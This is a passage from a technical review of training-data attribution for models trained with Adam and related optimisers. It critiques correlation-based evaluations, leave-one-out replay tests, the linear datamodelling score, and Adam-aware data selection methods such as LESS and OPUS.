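The fourth row comes from a test that Ding and colleagues call worst-case. They compared the linearised and full formulas on 50 randomly selected training samples, using only the first ten training steps, where the normalised update is largest. The Pearson correlation between the two formulas was 0.750 and the rank correlation was 0.846.

With so few samples the uncertainty is considerable. The usual 95% interval uses the Fisher transformation:

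$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.750) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{50-3}}\right)$$

This gives an interval of about 0.60 to 0.85. It assumes independent, roughly normally distributed samples, but samples from the same step share a history term, a denominator and a validation gradient. If all the samples together carried only as much information as ten independent ones, one per step, the interval would be 0.23 to 0.94.

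The correlation of 0.750 does not bound the approximation error, although the paper says it does so "under the most challenging conditions". A linear fit leaves 44% of the variance in the exact values unexplained, and the correlation would still be 0.750 if every estimate were ten times too large. Random sampling also measures typical agreement, whereas a bound would have to cover the worst example.

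Freezing can fail at any stage of training if per-example gradients are noisy, gradients spike, or parameters receive gradients again after a long gap, so the first ten steps are not necessarily the hardest.

The first step has no previous second moment to freeze, and Ding and colleagues don't explain how they handled it. If the code used zero, the affected scores would be enormous. A few extreme values would lower the Pearson correlation more than the rank correlation, which fits the reported pattern, although an ordinary skewed distribution could produce the same pattern.

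### Pooling examples from different steps

A correlation across several steps can be high even if the scores are useless for comparing examples within a step. Two steps with two examples each are enough to show this. As in the paper, a negative number means that the loss fell.

| Step | Exact value | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −1.01 | −0.99 |
| 1 | −0.99 | −1.01 |
| 2 | −0.21 | −0.19 |
| 2 | −0.19 | −0.21 |

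The correlation between the exact values and the estimates over all four rows is 0.999, although the estimates put the two examples in the wrong order in both steps. The history term contributes −1.00 to every exact value and estimate in the first step and −0.20 in the second. Subtracting it leaves exact values of −0.01 and 0.01 in each step and estimates of 0.01 and −0.01, which have a correlation of −1.

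Using rank correlation doesn't solve this. If there are ten steps with five examples each, and the steps' history terms are far enough apart, the pooled rank correlation is still 0.98 even when the approximation reverses the order of the examples within every step.

In general, suppose the exact and estimated values contain the same history term, with variance $V_h$ between steps, and that the examples' own parts have variance $V$ in both columns and a correlation of $c$ within steps. If these parts average zero in every step, the pooled correlation is

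$$r = \frac{V_h + cV}{V_h + V}$$

If the history term's standard deviation is seven times that of the examples' own parts, the correlation pooled across steps can be 0.98 even when the approximation and the exact computation don't agree at all within steps.

It is unclear whether this affects the published figures, because Ding and colleagues don't say whether their one-step tests combine samples from different steps. In the test on the first ten steps, each sample may have contributed one point from one step, ten points from ten steps, or a single total. If the tests pooled steps, the inflation could still have been small. With independent gradient noise, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and a batch of 16, the history term's standard deviation would be about half that of a solo update's own part, and pooling would raise a within-step correlation of zero to only 0.21. The inflation would be larger if the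 momentum consistently lowered the validation loss, but by amounts that varied a lot during training.

Pooling can also make good scores look bad. Suppose the exact values are 1 and 2 in each of two steps, and the estimates are 1 and 2 in the first step but 10 and 20 in the second. The estimates are in the right order within each step, but the pooled correlation is only 0.36. Early training could produce errors like this because the frozen denominator's accuracy changes quickly from one step to the next.

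### Reporting the result

The simplest remedy is to compute a rank correlation within each step and then average over steps. Deng and colleagues do this in their tests of how accuracy changes during training, smoothing the result over five steps. A single step isn't enough because, with 16 examples, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.26. Averaging over about 27 independent steps reduces the standard error to 0.05.

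Rank correlation is also less affected by single extreme examples, which are common. When Wang and colleagues plotted their scores for GPT-2, most were close to zero and a few were much higher. Suppose a batch has 15 examples whose exact and estimated values are unrelated, with a standard deviation of 1, and one example with a value of 20 in both. The Pearson correlation is about 0.96 and the rank correlation about 0.18. The Pearson correlation is high because the estimates correctly identify the one important example, but it doesn't indicate how accurate they are for the other 15.

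Ranks don't show the size of the values, so a test should also report a calibration slope, which is the slope of a line that predicts the exact values from the estimates after subtracting each step's average from both. A slope of 1 means that the estimates have the right scale. The slope is 0.95 for the frozen scores and exact Shapley values in the batch of four. A slope that is wrong but constant over training doesn't affect the ranking of totals for the whole run. If the slope drifts, examples from some steps get too much weight. Subtracting the averages hides any error that is the same for every example in a step, such as a history term included by mistake, so the test should also compare the averages themselves.

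The third figure is a relative error for the step as a whole:

$$\frac{\sum_i |\text{estimate}_i - \text{exact}_i|}{\sum_i |\text{exact}_i|}$$

For the same batch of four it is 5.3%. Dividing the totals avoids calculating an error for each example, which becomes huge when the exact value is near zero, so there is no need to discard outliers. A score that ranks the examples perfectly but has the wrong scale still gets a poor result.

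## Checking scores by replaying training

An example's effect on the finished model can be measured by rerunning the later training steps without the example. The resulting change in the final loss is called its TSLOO. This replay is needed because one-step tests can't show whether a score predicts the effect on the finished model. Each example tested can take as much compute as a whole training run, so the published tests use small models or short runs.

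### How to run a replay

One first trains the model once, recording the initial weights, the contents of every batch and the learning rate at every step. For each of several randomly chosen training examples, one then repeats the run with that example missing from one step and evaluates the final model on a set of held-out queries. The TSLOO value for an example and a query is the loss on that query after the repeated run minus the loss after the original run. Each replay gives a value for every query, so *dattri-LLM* obtained 3,200 values, from 50 removals and 64 queries, with only 51 runs. The usual summary is the rank correlation between scores and TSLOO values across the removed examples, computed for each query and then averaged.

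A replay matches the original run until the step where the example is removed, so it can start from a copy of the parameters and moments saved just before that step. If the removals are spread evenly over training, this halves the computation.

The removed example's place in its batch has to stay empty. Deleting the example from the dataset makes a data loader with a fixed batch size move every later example forward by one place, which changes all the later batches too. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, warn about this shift. Multiplying the example's loss by zero avoids it, and the batch's loss is still divided by the full batch size.

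Many runs use each example several times, but TSLOO covers only one use. Wang and colleagues trained a small digit classifier for three epochs with SGD and tested their data value embeddings by removing examples either from the last epoch alone or from all three. For removal from all three, they added up each example's embeddings. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the real changes in both tests. Classical influence functions gave each example the same score in both tests, and those scores correlated only very weakly with the real changes. Removal from the last epoch is the easier test for the embeddings because few training steps follow the removal.

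### The noise floor

Removing one example from one step changes the parameters very little. If the gradients are mostly independent noise, $\beta_1$ is 0.9 and the batch size is 32, we calculate that a typical removal late in training changes a parameter by about 1.8% of the learning rate, or $1.8\times10^{-7}$ at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

For a weight of about 0.05, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are $3.7\times10^{-9}$ apart, which is close enough to register the example's effect. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, they are 0.00024 apart, so rounding would erase the whole update of $10^{-5}$, including the example's share. Training code usually avoids this by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights, but other rounding errors remain. Nvidia's TF32 mode rounds the inputs of matrix multiplications to fewer bits, and the gap between its numbers near 0.05 is more than a hundred times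 the size of the example's effect. A loss of 3 stored in bfloat16 can change only in steps of 0.016.

If the software draws dropout's random numbers for the whole batch at once, removing an example can change which parts of the network dropout switches off for the others. *dattri-LLM* therefore turned dropout off. It also used deterministic kernels (low-level routines that return identical results each time) and 32-bit arithmetic without TF32. All runs for a model started from the same copy of its weights.

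Repeating the *unmodified* run several times gives the noise floor, which is the standard deviation of each query's final loss across the repeats. Every TSLOO value for a query subtracts the same original loss, so noise in that one number doesn't affect the ranking. Noise in the replays does. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects and $\sigma$ the noise floor, even perfect scores would have an expected Pearson correlation of only about

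$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(\sigma/\tau)^2}}$$

This is 0.95 when the noise is a third as large as the effects and 0.71 when the two are equal. Averaging over queries helps less than it would if their noise were independent. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that all queries share the same training run, so their noise is correlated.

With deterministic kernels, repeated runs are identical, so the noise floor appears to be zero even if rounding still distorts small effects. A better check in that case is to shuffle the examples *within* each batch, which leaves the update mathematically the same but changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding.

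Retraining with new random choices makes the noise much larger. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* notes that this noise often hides the effect of removing a single example. On a small regression problem, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* found that the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing one example was close to zero, and became high only after averaging over very many random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) reduced the noise by using the same initial weights and batches, within each seed, for the full run and its 50 removal runs. With 50 seeds, this still took 2,550 runs, compared with 51 for the replay test in *dattri-LLM*.

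Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue, however, that training can be chaotic, so a small change to the data can lead to a quite different solution even when all the random choices are fixed. TSLOO is still the correct answer for that run, but a method that assumes small displacements can't predict it, and the answer may not hold for another seed.

### AdamW-influence and the gradient descent version

Deng and colleagues compared AdamW-influence, which follows the exact one-step derivative through later Adam steps, with the equivalent method for gradient descent. They used four kinds of model, all trained with AdamW:

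- A small fully connected network and a convolutional network each trained on 4,992 handwritten digits for 78 steps. The tests used 200 removed examples and 500 queries.
- GPT-2 continued its pretraining on 65,000 to 262,000 tokens of Wikipedia text for three epochs, which is 48 or 96 steps. The tests used 50 removed examples and 256 queries.
- A Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained on 512 instructions for 64 steps. The tests again used 50 removed examples, and the queries came from a different task, summarising conversations.

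The table gives the rank correlation with TSLOO at selected learning rates.

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Gradient descent version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | $10^{-6}$ | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| Fully connected | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Fully connected | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Fully connected | $10^{-2}$ | 0.043 | 0.023 |
| Convolutional | $10^{-6}$ | 0.767 | 0.523 |
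| Convolutional | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| GPT-2, 65,000 tokens | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 65,000 tokens | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2, 262,000 tokens | $10^{-5}$ | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| GPT-2, 262,000 tokens | $10^{-4}$ | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| Llama | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Llama | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

AdamW-influence did better in every case. On GPT-2 its correlation was roughly twice as high, a large practical difference from a starting point of 0.4 or 0.5. The relative improvements the paper quotes are less informative. The largest, 500%, is the convolutional network's rise from 0.015 to 0.090, and both scores are too low to be of much use.

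The best result comes from a network that had hardly trained. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate per step at most, so 78 steps at $10^{-6}$ move it by less than 0.0001. At Adam's default learning rate of 0.001, the correlation for the same network is 0.205. The GPT-2 runs are closer to real fine-tuning, but their good results come from short runs. With 262,000 tokens and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, the correlation for AdamW-influence falls to 0.327, lower than that of the gradient descent version on the shorter run.

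The Llama runs were also unusual because training ended 64 steps into a 100-step warm-up. The learning rate therefore reached only about 64% of its nominal peak.

For the convolutional network, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ didn't improve the correlation, which went from 0.791 to 0.767. An error that doesn't shrink with the learning rate must be limiting the result. It could come from the random mask, which left out a quarter of this network's coordinates. It could also come from rounding in the TSLOO values, since the effects they measure shrink with the learning rate.

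When Deng and colleagues trained the two digit classifiers with SGD instead, the order reversed. At a learning rate of 0.001, the gradient descent version scored 0.707 on the fully connected network and 0.808 on the convolutional one, while AdamW-influence scored 0.047 and 0.036. This is good evidence that the advantage comes from matching the optimiser, not from the AdamW formula being better in general. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, however, AdamW-influence still scored 0.833 on the fully connected network, so either formula can rank examples fairly well when training barely changes the network.

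These experiments don't test the frozen denominator. AdamW-influence includes momentum, Adam's scaling and the denominator's response, while the gradient descent version omits all three, so the gap between the two reflects the combined effect of omitting them. Measuring the effect of freezing would require testing a third version, with momentum and a frozen denominator, on the same replays.

### Splitting the error

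Deng and colleagues also divide the error of the gradient descent version into three parts. Let $\Delta\theta$ be the real change in the final parameters when an example is removed, and let $\widehat{\Delta\theta}$ be the estimate from AdamW-influence. Write $E_{\text{SGD}}$ and $E_{\text{Adam}}$ for the errors of the two methods in predicting TSLOO. Then

$$|E_{\text{SGD}}| = \underbrace{|E_{\text{SGD}}| - |E_{\text{Adam}}|}_{\text{optimiser mismatch}} + \underbrace{\big|g_{\text{val}}\cdot(\Delta\theta - \widehat{\Delta\theta})\big|}_{\text{update estimation}} + \text{residual}$$

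with the validation gradient taken at the final parameters. The residual contains the curvature of the validation loss, along with rounding and hardware noise.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing an example raises the loss by 10 units, the gradient descent version predicts 4, and AdamW-influence predicts 8. The validation gradient's dot product with the real parameter change is 9.5. The gradient descent version is wrong by 6, of which optimiser mismatch accounts for 4, update estimation for 1.5 and the residual for 0.5. For a single example, the optimiser mismatch part can be negative if AdamW-influence happens to do worse than the gradient descent version, and the residual can be negative if two errors partly cancel.

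On the fully connected digit classifier, the residual was small at all three learning rates tested, from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$, so the final loss was close to linear over the distance that removing one example moved the parameters. Almost all the error left after switching to AdamW-influence came from update estimation, that is, from predicting where the parameters would end up.

Deng and colleagues attribute the update-estimation error to the first-order expansion of the training steps. But their algorithm also replaces the Hessian with outer products of gradients, so the update-estimation error includes any error from that substitution too. One could separate the two errors by tracking the effect of removing a few examples through the later training steps with exact Hessian products.

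Optimiser mismatch caused a larger share of the error at lower learning rates and later in training. Updates are easier to estimate in both cases, so using a formula for the wrong optimiser becomes the main problem. Matching the formula to the optimiser therefore matters most where the scores could be accurate.

The remaining error in the final parameters grew with the learning rate and the number of steps still to come. On its own, this is weak evidence that the approximation gets worse, because a higher learning rate also makes the example's real effect larger. But the rank correlation among examples from the same step, which a change of scale can't affect, also fell as the learning rate rose, and it improved towards the end of training.

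An error in the Hessian would produce the same pattern. The Hessian is used only to calculate how an example's displacement changes later gradients, and these changes matter more with larger steps and a longer run.

### The comparison in dattri-LLM

*dattri-LLM* tested more methods on larger models. It trained GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and OLMo-3-7B on 512 blocks of 128 tokens from Wikipedia, in 16 AdamW updates with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. It compared AdamW-influence with MAGIC, which differentiates the whole run exactly; SOURCE, which averages over stretches of training; and two influence-function methods that use only the final model. Of those two, EK-FAC approximates the inverse Hessian layer by layer, and TrackStar compresses the gradients to save storage. A dash means the method needed more memory or disk space than the test allowed, or couldn't run with OLMo's training code.

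| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B | Seconds on GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW-influence, all coordinates | 0.845 | – | – | 1,137 |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 8,192 | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 28 |
| AdamW-influence, masks of 512 | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 | 10 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – | 1,265 |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 0.275 | – | 846 |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 | 17 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 0.332 | 0.374 | 34 |

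(The times cover scoring all 64 queries. The EK-FAC row is the library's own full-size version. A separate implementation scored 0.681 on GPT-2.)

Masked AdamW-influence is the most accurate method on the two larger models. On GPT-2, the difference between AdamW-influence and MAGIC is too small to show which is more accurate. With 50 removed examples, a rank correlation of 0.845 for one query has a 95% interval of about 0.72 to 0.92. Averaging over 64 queries narrows the interval, but by an unknown amount because all the queries use the same 50 removals. *dattri-LLM* used only one seed per model.

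Such figures can vary considerably with the details of the test. Deng and colleagues earlier reported 0.842 for GPT-2 with the same block length and peak learning rate and ten masks of 512 coordinates, while masks of that size gave 0.680 in *dattri-LLM*. The earlier test ran for three epochs instead of one and used different removed examples and queries. The comparison is also not fully independent, since three of the library's five authors, Deng, Hu and Ma, developed AdamW-influence.

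MAGIC scores lower than expected, given that it computes exact derivatives and 16 small updates should be an easy case. Rounding in the TSLOO values could explain part of the shortfall. Another possible reason is that the run consists entirely of early steps, where derivatives poorly predict the effect of removing an example. At the first step the derivative is zero, but removing one example from a batch of 32 with purely random gradients flips the sign of the update for about 6% of the parameters.

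Timing also matters unusually much because the run is short. An example from the first step affects 16 updates through momentum, while one from the last step affects only one. By our calculation, with a constant learning rate and denominator, the first example has about 23 times the total weight of the last. The actual learning rate fell towards the end of the run, which further reduces the weight of late examples.

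About 94% of the pairs among 50 randomly chosen examples come from different steps. If most training blocks lower the loss on similar text, a good part of a score's correlation can therefore come from accounting for when each example appeared in training. AdamW-influence and MAGIC take this timing into account, but EK-FAC and TrackStar can't, because they use only the final model. Ranking the examples by this timing weight alone would be a useful control. Without it, the table is weak evidence about how well the methods distinguish examples in the same batch.

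### Removing many examples at once

Most research on data attribution uses a different test, the linear datamodelling score, or LDS. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed it because measuring every example's effect separately takes too much compute. One draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. For a given query, let $f(S_j)$ be the resulting model's output, for example its loss, and let $\tau_i$ be the score of example $i$. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores, and

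$$\text{LDS} = \text{rank correlation between } f(S_j) \text{ and } \sum_{i\in S_j}\tau_i$$

taken over the $m$ subsets and then averaged over queries. (The scores must have the matching sign, so that a helpful example has a negative score if the output is a loss.)

In the original version, each model may start from different random weights, so the score has to predict average behaviour. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initial weights and the order of the data, as in a TSLOO replay, and give the dropped examples a weight of zero. They argue that otherwise randomness creates an error that no attribution method can remove.

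With a random 1% of the data dropped, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the better existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, it reached 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right scale, while the other methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

It is less clear how far this applies to Adam. The image classifier was trained using SGD with momentum. The language models were trained using Adam, but with a small constant added under the square root to stop the derivatives from blowing up. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) repeated the GPT-2 experiment in *Bergson*, an attribution library, with a constant of $10^{-6}$, which keeps Adam's denominator at 0.001 or above. If the batch gradient has a norm of 1, a typical entry for GPT-2 is about 0.00009.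 The denominator would then be almost constant for a typical parameter, and the optimiser would be close to SGD with momentum. Parameters with much larger gradients would still get Adam's usual scaling.

In that experiment, Quirke and colleagues retrained GPT-2 400 times. The table sets their results beside those from the replay test.

| Method | LDS, *Bergson* | TSLOO, *dattri-LLM* |
| --- | --- | --- |
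| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.833 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.773 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.664 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.523 |

The methods rank in the same order, but the approximate ones do far worse in the first column. That training run had 288 steps instead of 16 and a peak learning rate 80 times as high, so the approximations had much more time to become inaccurate. AdamW-influence wasn't tested, but its accuracy fell on longer runs and at higher learning rates in the tests by Deng and colleagues, which suggests that it would have fallen here too.

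The two tests also measure different things. Dropping 1% of CIFAR-10 removes 500 images from every epoch. If the images' effects are independent, the effect of removing 500 varies about 22 times as much between subsets as the effect of removing one varies between images. The training noise stays the same, so LDS is much less sensitive to it. This advantage disappears when each subset leaves out only one example, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that LDS dropped sharply in that case.

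LDS also assumes that effects add up, so scores that are exactly right for single removals can still get a low LDS if the examples interact.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that a single badly scaled score can also sharply lower an LDS. Suppose 99 of 100 examples have correct scores of typical size 1, but one unimportant example has a score of 50. If each subset contains half of the examples, that one error contributes five times as much variation to the predictions as all the correct scores together. The correlation between predictions and truth falls to about 0.2, while a rank correlation over the 100 individual examples would hardly change.

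LDS can't detect an error that is the same in every score. All the subsets have the same size, so adding a constant to each score adds the same amount to each prediction. LDS would therefore miss a history term included by mistake if the term added the same total to every example's score over the run. A high LDS also doesn't guarantee accurate scores for individual examples, since errors can average out within a group and a few influential examples may account for most of the variation.

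Retraining a large model hundreds of times isn't practical, but a test that removes only the highest-scoring data needs far fewer runs. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to score how much each token improved its answers to biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, whereas removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The top-scoring tokens were clearly more useful than random ones, but this test doesn't check the order within the top 10% or the scores of the other 90%.

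## Data selection with Adam-aware scores

People often compute these scores to choose training data, keeping the examples that score highest for some target task. Checking whether the model then does better on that task is a much weaker test of the scores' accuracy than replaying training.

Selection uses only the order of the examples, and a rough order is enough. If scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the better-scoring half of the candidates has an average true effect $0.80\,r$ standard deviations above the mean. A score with a correlation of 0.3 therefore achieves 30% of the gain of a perfect score. The outcome also depends on choices unrelated to Adam, such as which held-out examples are used to compute the validation gradient and how the method avoids near-duplicates.

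Accurate scores can also lead to a poor selection. The top-scoring examples may all teach the model the same thing, and a lower loss may not produce more correct answers. Experiments that change only the scoring formula are the most informative, but few experiments do this.

### LESS

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) presents an early Adam-aware score for choosing a language model's fine-tuning data. Given a handful of examples of the target task, the method selects training data from a pool of about 270,000 examples.

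They first fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs. This warm-up uses LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. At the checkpoint saved after each epoch, they put every candidate's gradient through Adam's full nonlinear rule, using moments from the warm-up. The result is a solo update, which a random projection then shortens to 8,192 numbers. The score is

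$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{4} \bar\eta_k\, \cos\!\big(g_{\text{val}}^{(k)},\; u^{(k)}(g_i)\big)$$

where $\bar\eta_k$ is the average learning rate in epoch $k$. If the target task has several subtasks, each candidate keeps its highest score on any of them. The final training run uses the top 5% of the pool.

The projection has to come after Adam's rule, and it adds an error of about 0.01 to a cosine near zero. With LoRA, the score covers only effects on the added matrices. In Llama-2-7B, these have less than 2% as many parameters as the model.

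The cosine is meant to correct a bias towards short answers. An example's loss is an average over the tokens of its answer, and longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. Xia and colleagues found that with a plain dot product, short examples dominated the selection and performance was much worse. But the cosine also discards the size of an example's effect, so the score no longer estimates a change in loss.

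The history term can change the ranking under a cosine, although it would only add the same constant to every candidate's dot product. Suppose the validation gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the history term is $(0.2, 0)$. A candidate that adds $(0.1, 0.3)$ has a solo update of $(0.3, 0.3)$ and a cosine of 0.71. A candidate with no gradient has a solo update of $(0.2, 0)$, ignoring the slight decay of the denominator, and a cosine of 1, so it ranks first even though the model would learn nothing from it. The distortion should be smaller if the warm-up used large batches and the gradients were noisy, because a candidate's own part of the solo update then outweighs the history.

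Finally, the gradients and moments come from four points in a short run on other data, so the score can't measure a candidate's effect at any particular step of the final run.

Even so, models trained on the selected 5% often did better than models trained on the whole pool on exam questions, multilingual reading comprehension and difficult reasoning problems.

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues examined which parts of such methods matter in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026). They compared the gradient features of LESS with two kinds of features that need no gradients: a language model's internal activations and the output of a sentence encoder. For each kind of feature, they sorted a pool of examples into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Only the LESS distances reliably predicted the loss on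 the target examples.

That is encouraging, since a gradient score is meant to predict loss. But lower loss often didn't lead to better task performance. On four of the five tasks, the closest group by sentence-encoder distance performed better than the closest group by LESS distance, despite a much higher loss. Random subsets were often competitive, especially when the budget allowed more training examples. In some settings, even the strongest methods didn't improve on the model without fine-tuning. With a different candidate pool, LESS distances still predicted loss, but the alternatives matched or beat LESS on the tasks.

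The selection rule mattered too. Nayak and colleagues kept the LESS features and changed only how they picked examples from them. The original rule, which scores each candidate by its best match with any target example and keeps the highest scorers, gave the highest loss of all the rules on three of the five tasks. A rule that cycles through the target examples, picking the closest remaining candidate for each, tended to work best at small budgets. The comparison doesn't test the Adam part of LESS, because it includes no method that uses unscaled gradients.

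### OPUS

At every pretraining step, *OPUS* scores a buffer of candidate texts and trains on some of them. Its score for AdamW is the linear score with a frozen denominator, without the history term and weight decay because they are the same for every candidate. The derivation first freezes the second moment at its decayed history and later switches to the previous step's value. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the two denominators differ by the same factor for every parameter, so the switch doesn't change the order of the linear scores.

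The method picks texts one at a time. Write $p_i$ for a candidate's gradient after the frozen scaling. The candidate's score, given the texts already chosen, is

$$U_i = \eta\; p_i\cdot g_{\text{val}} \;-\; \eta^2\; p_i\cdot\!\!\sum_{j\ \text{chosen}} p_j$$

The second part is the curvature term with the Hessian replaced by the identity matrix, which treats the validation loss as equally curved in every direction. This part is better understood as a penalty on near-duplicates than as an estimate of curvature. Dropping the history is harmless in the first part of the formula, but in the second it means the penalty no longer accounts for a candidate's similarity to the momentum.

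For Muon, *OPUS* uses a similar frozen map. Muon makes the singular values of each layer's momentum matrix roughly equal by applying five rounds of a polynomial called the Newton–Schulz iteration. *OPUS* instead builds one matrix from a reference direction available before the step and multiplies every candidate's gradient by it, so the result is linear in the gradient and the history term again drops out. The published formula uses the polynomial for only one round, which evens out the singular values less than Muon's five rounds do.

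Freezing the map also changes which candidates score highly. For a matrix with a single column, the ideal Muon update is the momentum divided by its length. A small gradient parallel to the momentum doesn't change that update, but the frozen map gives it full weight. Scores that treat the gradient clipping factor as fixed make the same error.

The table shows average accuracy on ten benchmarks, in percent, after training on 30 billion tokens of web text. GREATS is an earlier method that scores candidates with unscaled gradients. The last column shows random selection with twice as many training tokens.

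| Model and optimiser | Random | GREATS | OPUS | Random, 60 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large, AdamW | 39.29 | 39.67 | 41.43 | 39.60 |
| GPT-2 XL, AdamW | 40.36 | 39.25 | 41.01 | 41.29 |
| GPT-2 Large, Muon | 39.72 | 39.41 | 40.25 | 40.13 |
| GPT-2 XL, Muon | 40.29 | 39.23 | 41.75 | 41.29 |

*OPUS* beats both alternatives in every row at the same number of training tokens. The comparison with GREATS doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser's scaling, though, because GREATS selects texts greedily, while OPUS samples them with probabilities proportional to $e^{U_i/\tau}$, using a temperature $\tau$ of 0.9.

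The method's results depend on more than the scores. In an ablation on GPT-2 XL with Muon, selecting greedily by the same scores gives an average of 40.49, barely above random selection. Using a standard validation set instead of texts chosen to resemble the benchmarks gives 41.03.

Most of the gain in this setting comes from one benchmark, the Winograd Schema Challenge, where accuracy rises from 36.5% to 48.1%. Each question has two options, so both figures are below the 50% expected from guessing. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/104, which suggests a test of 104 questions and a difference of 12 answers. Without this benchmark, we calculate the following averages:

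| Version | All ten benchmarks | Without Winograd |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 40.29 | 40.71 |
| Greedy | 40.49 | 40.92 |
| Standard validation set | 41.03 | 41.42 |
| Full OPUS | 41.75 | 41.05 |

The full method then does worse than the version with a standard validation set and only slightly better than the greedy version. The AdamW results for GPT-2 Large are better evidence that the method works, because those gains are spread over several benchmarks.

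It is also unclear how strongly the scores influenced the choice. If two candidates' predicted effects on the loss differ by 0.01, one is only about 1% more likely to be chosen than the other at a temperature of 0.9. Unless the code rescales the scores first, the selection would be close to random.

### Pruning and source identification

Ding and colleagues tested their Adam scores by removing training data. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a dataset for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. They removed the lowest-scoring, highest-scoring or random examples, retrained the model, and measured its accuracy on 872 validation sentences. (Here a high score means a helpful example, the reverse of the sign in their formula.) They repeated the experiment with gradient descent scores and averaged all results over three seeds.

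| Training and scoring | Share removed | Lowest-scoring removed | Random removed | Highest-scoring removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdamW | 10% | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| AdamW | 20% | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.861 |
| AdamW | 30% | 0.868 | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| SGD | 10% | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| SGD | 20% | 0.823 | 0.771 | 0.765 |
| SGD | 30% | 0.712 | 0.676 | 0.638 |

Under AdamW, the results fall in the expected order at every level, so the scores carry some information about which examples help. The differences are small. Removing low-scoring examples instead of random ones gets about 15 more of the 872 sentences right at the 10% level, 3 more at 20% and 7 more at 30%. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the full dataset, so we can't tell whether removing the low-scoring examples was better than keeping them.

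Ding and colleagues take the lower accuracies in the SGD rows as support for Adam-aware scoring. But they changed both the scores and the retraining optimiser, which went from AdamW with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ to SGD with momentum and a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$. Even after removing a random 30% of the data, the SGD model is 18 percentage points less accurate than the AdamW model. Random removal uses no scores, so this gap must come from training.

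Gradient descent scores beat random removal under their own optimiser by 2.6, 5.2 and 3.6 percentage points at the three levels, while Adam-aware scores beat it under Adam by 1.7, 0.4 and 0.8. That doesn't show that gradient descent scores are better either, because a poorly trained model may have more to gain from a good choice of data. Isolating the value of Adam-aware scoring would require computing both kinds of score on the same AdamW run, removing the lowest-scoring examples according to each, and retraining with AdamW both times.

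A second experiment used DistilGPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text. Ding and colleagues had a language model rewrite a training passage and used the rewritten version as the query. They checked where the original passage ranked among about 1,000 training passages, with lower ranks being better. BM25 is a standard keyword-search formula.

| Method | Partly identical text | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase | Similar topic only |
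| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam scores | 3.4 | 6.6 | 96.6 | 69.4 |
| Gradient descent scores | 166.4 | 150.0 | 192.6 | 233.0 |
| Influence functions | 140.8 | 151.8 | 152.6 | 150.4 |
| BM25 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 169.8 | 328.4 |

The Adam scores do far better than the gradient descent scores on every kind of query. One plausible reason is that unscaled dot products favour passages with large gradients regardless of the query. *OptiSelect* notes that TrackStar, one of the attribution methods in the replay tests, had this problem before its developers corrected for Adam's second moment.

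Finding a query's source is a different task from measuring influence. Other passages may have lowered the loss on the query more than its source did, and a keyword search finds the source of a light paraphrase without using the model. The ranks also look noisy, since the Adam scores do better on queries that share only a topic with the source than on heavy paraphrases of it.

### Changing the optimiser and the score separately

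*OptiSelect* compares online selection under five optimisers, using models with 124 million and 720 million parameters. At each step, the method scores a set of texts and trains on half of them. The validation gradient comes from a mixture of question-answering tasks. The table shows how much selection lowered the loss on held-out examples from those tasks.

| Optimiser | 124 million parameters | 720 million parameters |
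| --- | --- | --- |
| AdEMAMix (AdamW with a second, slower momentum) | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 0.119 | 0.104 |
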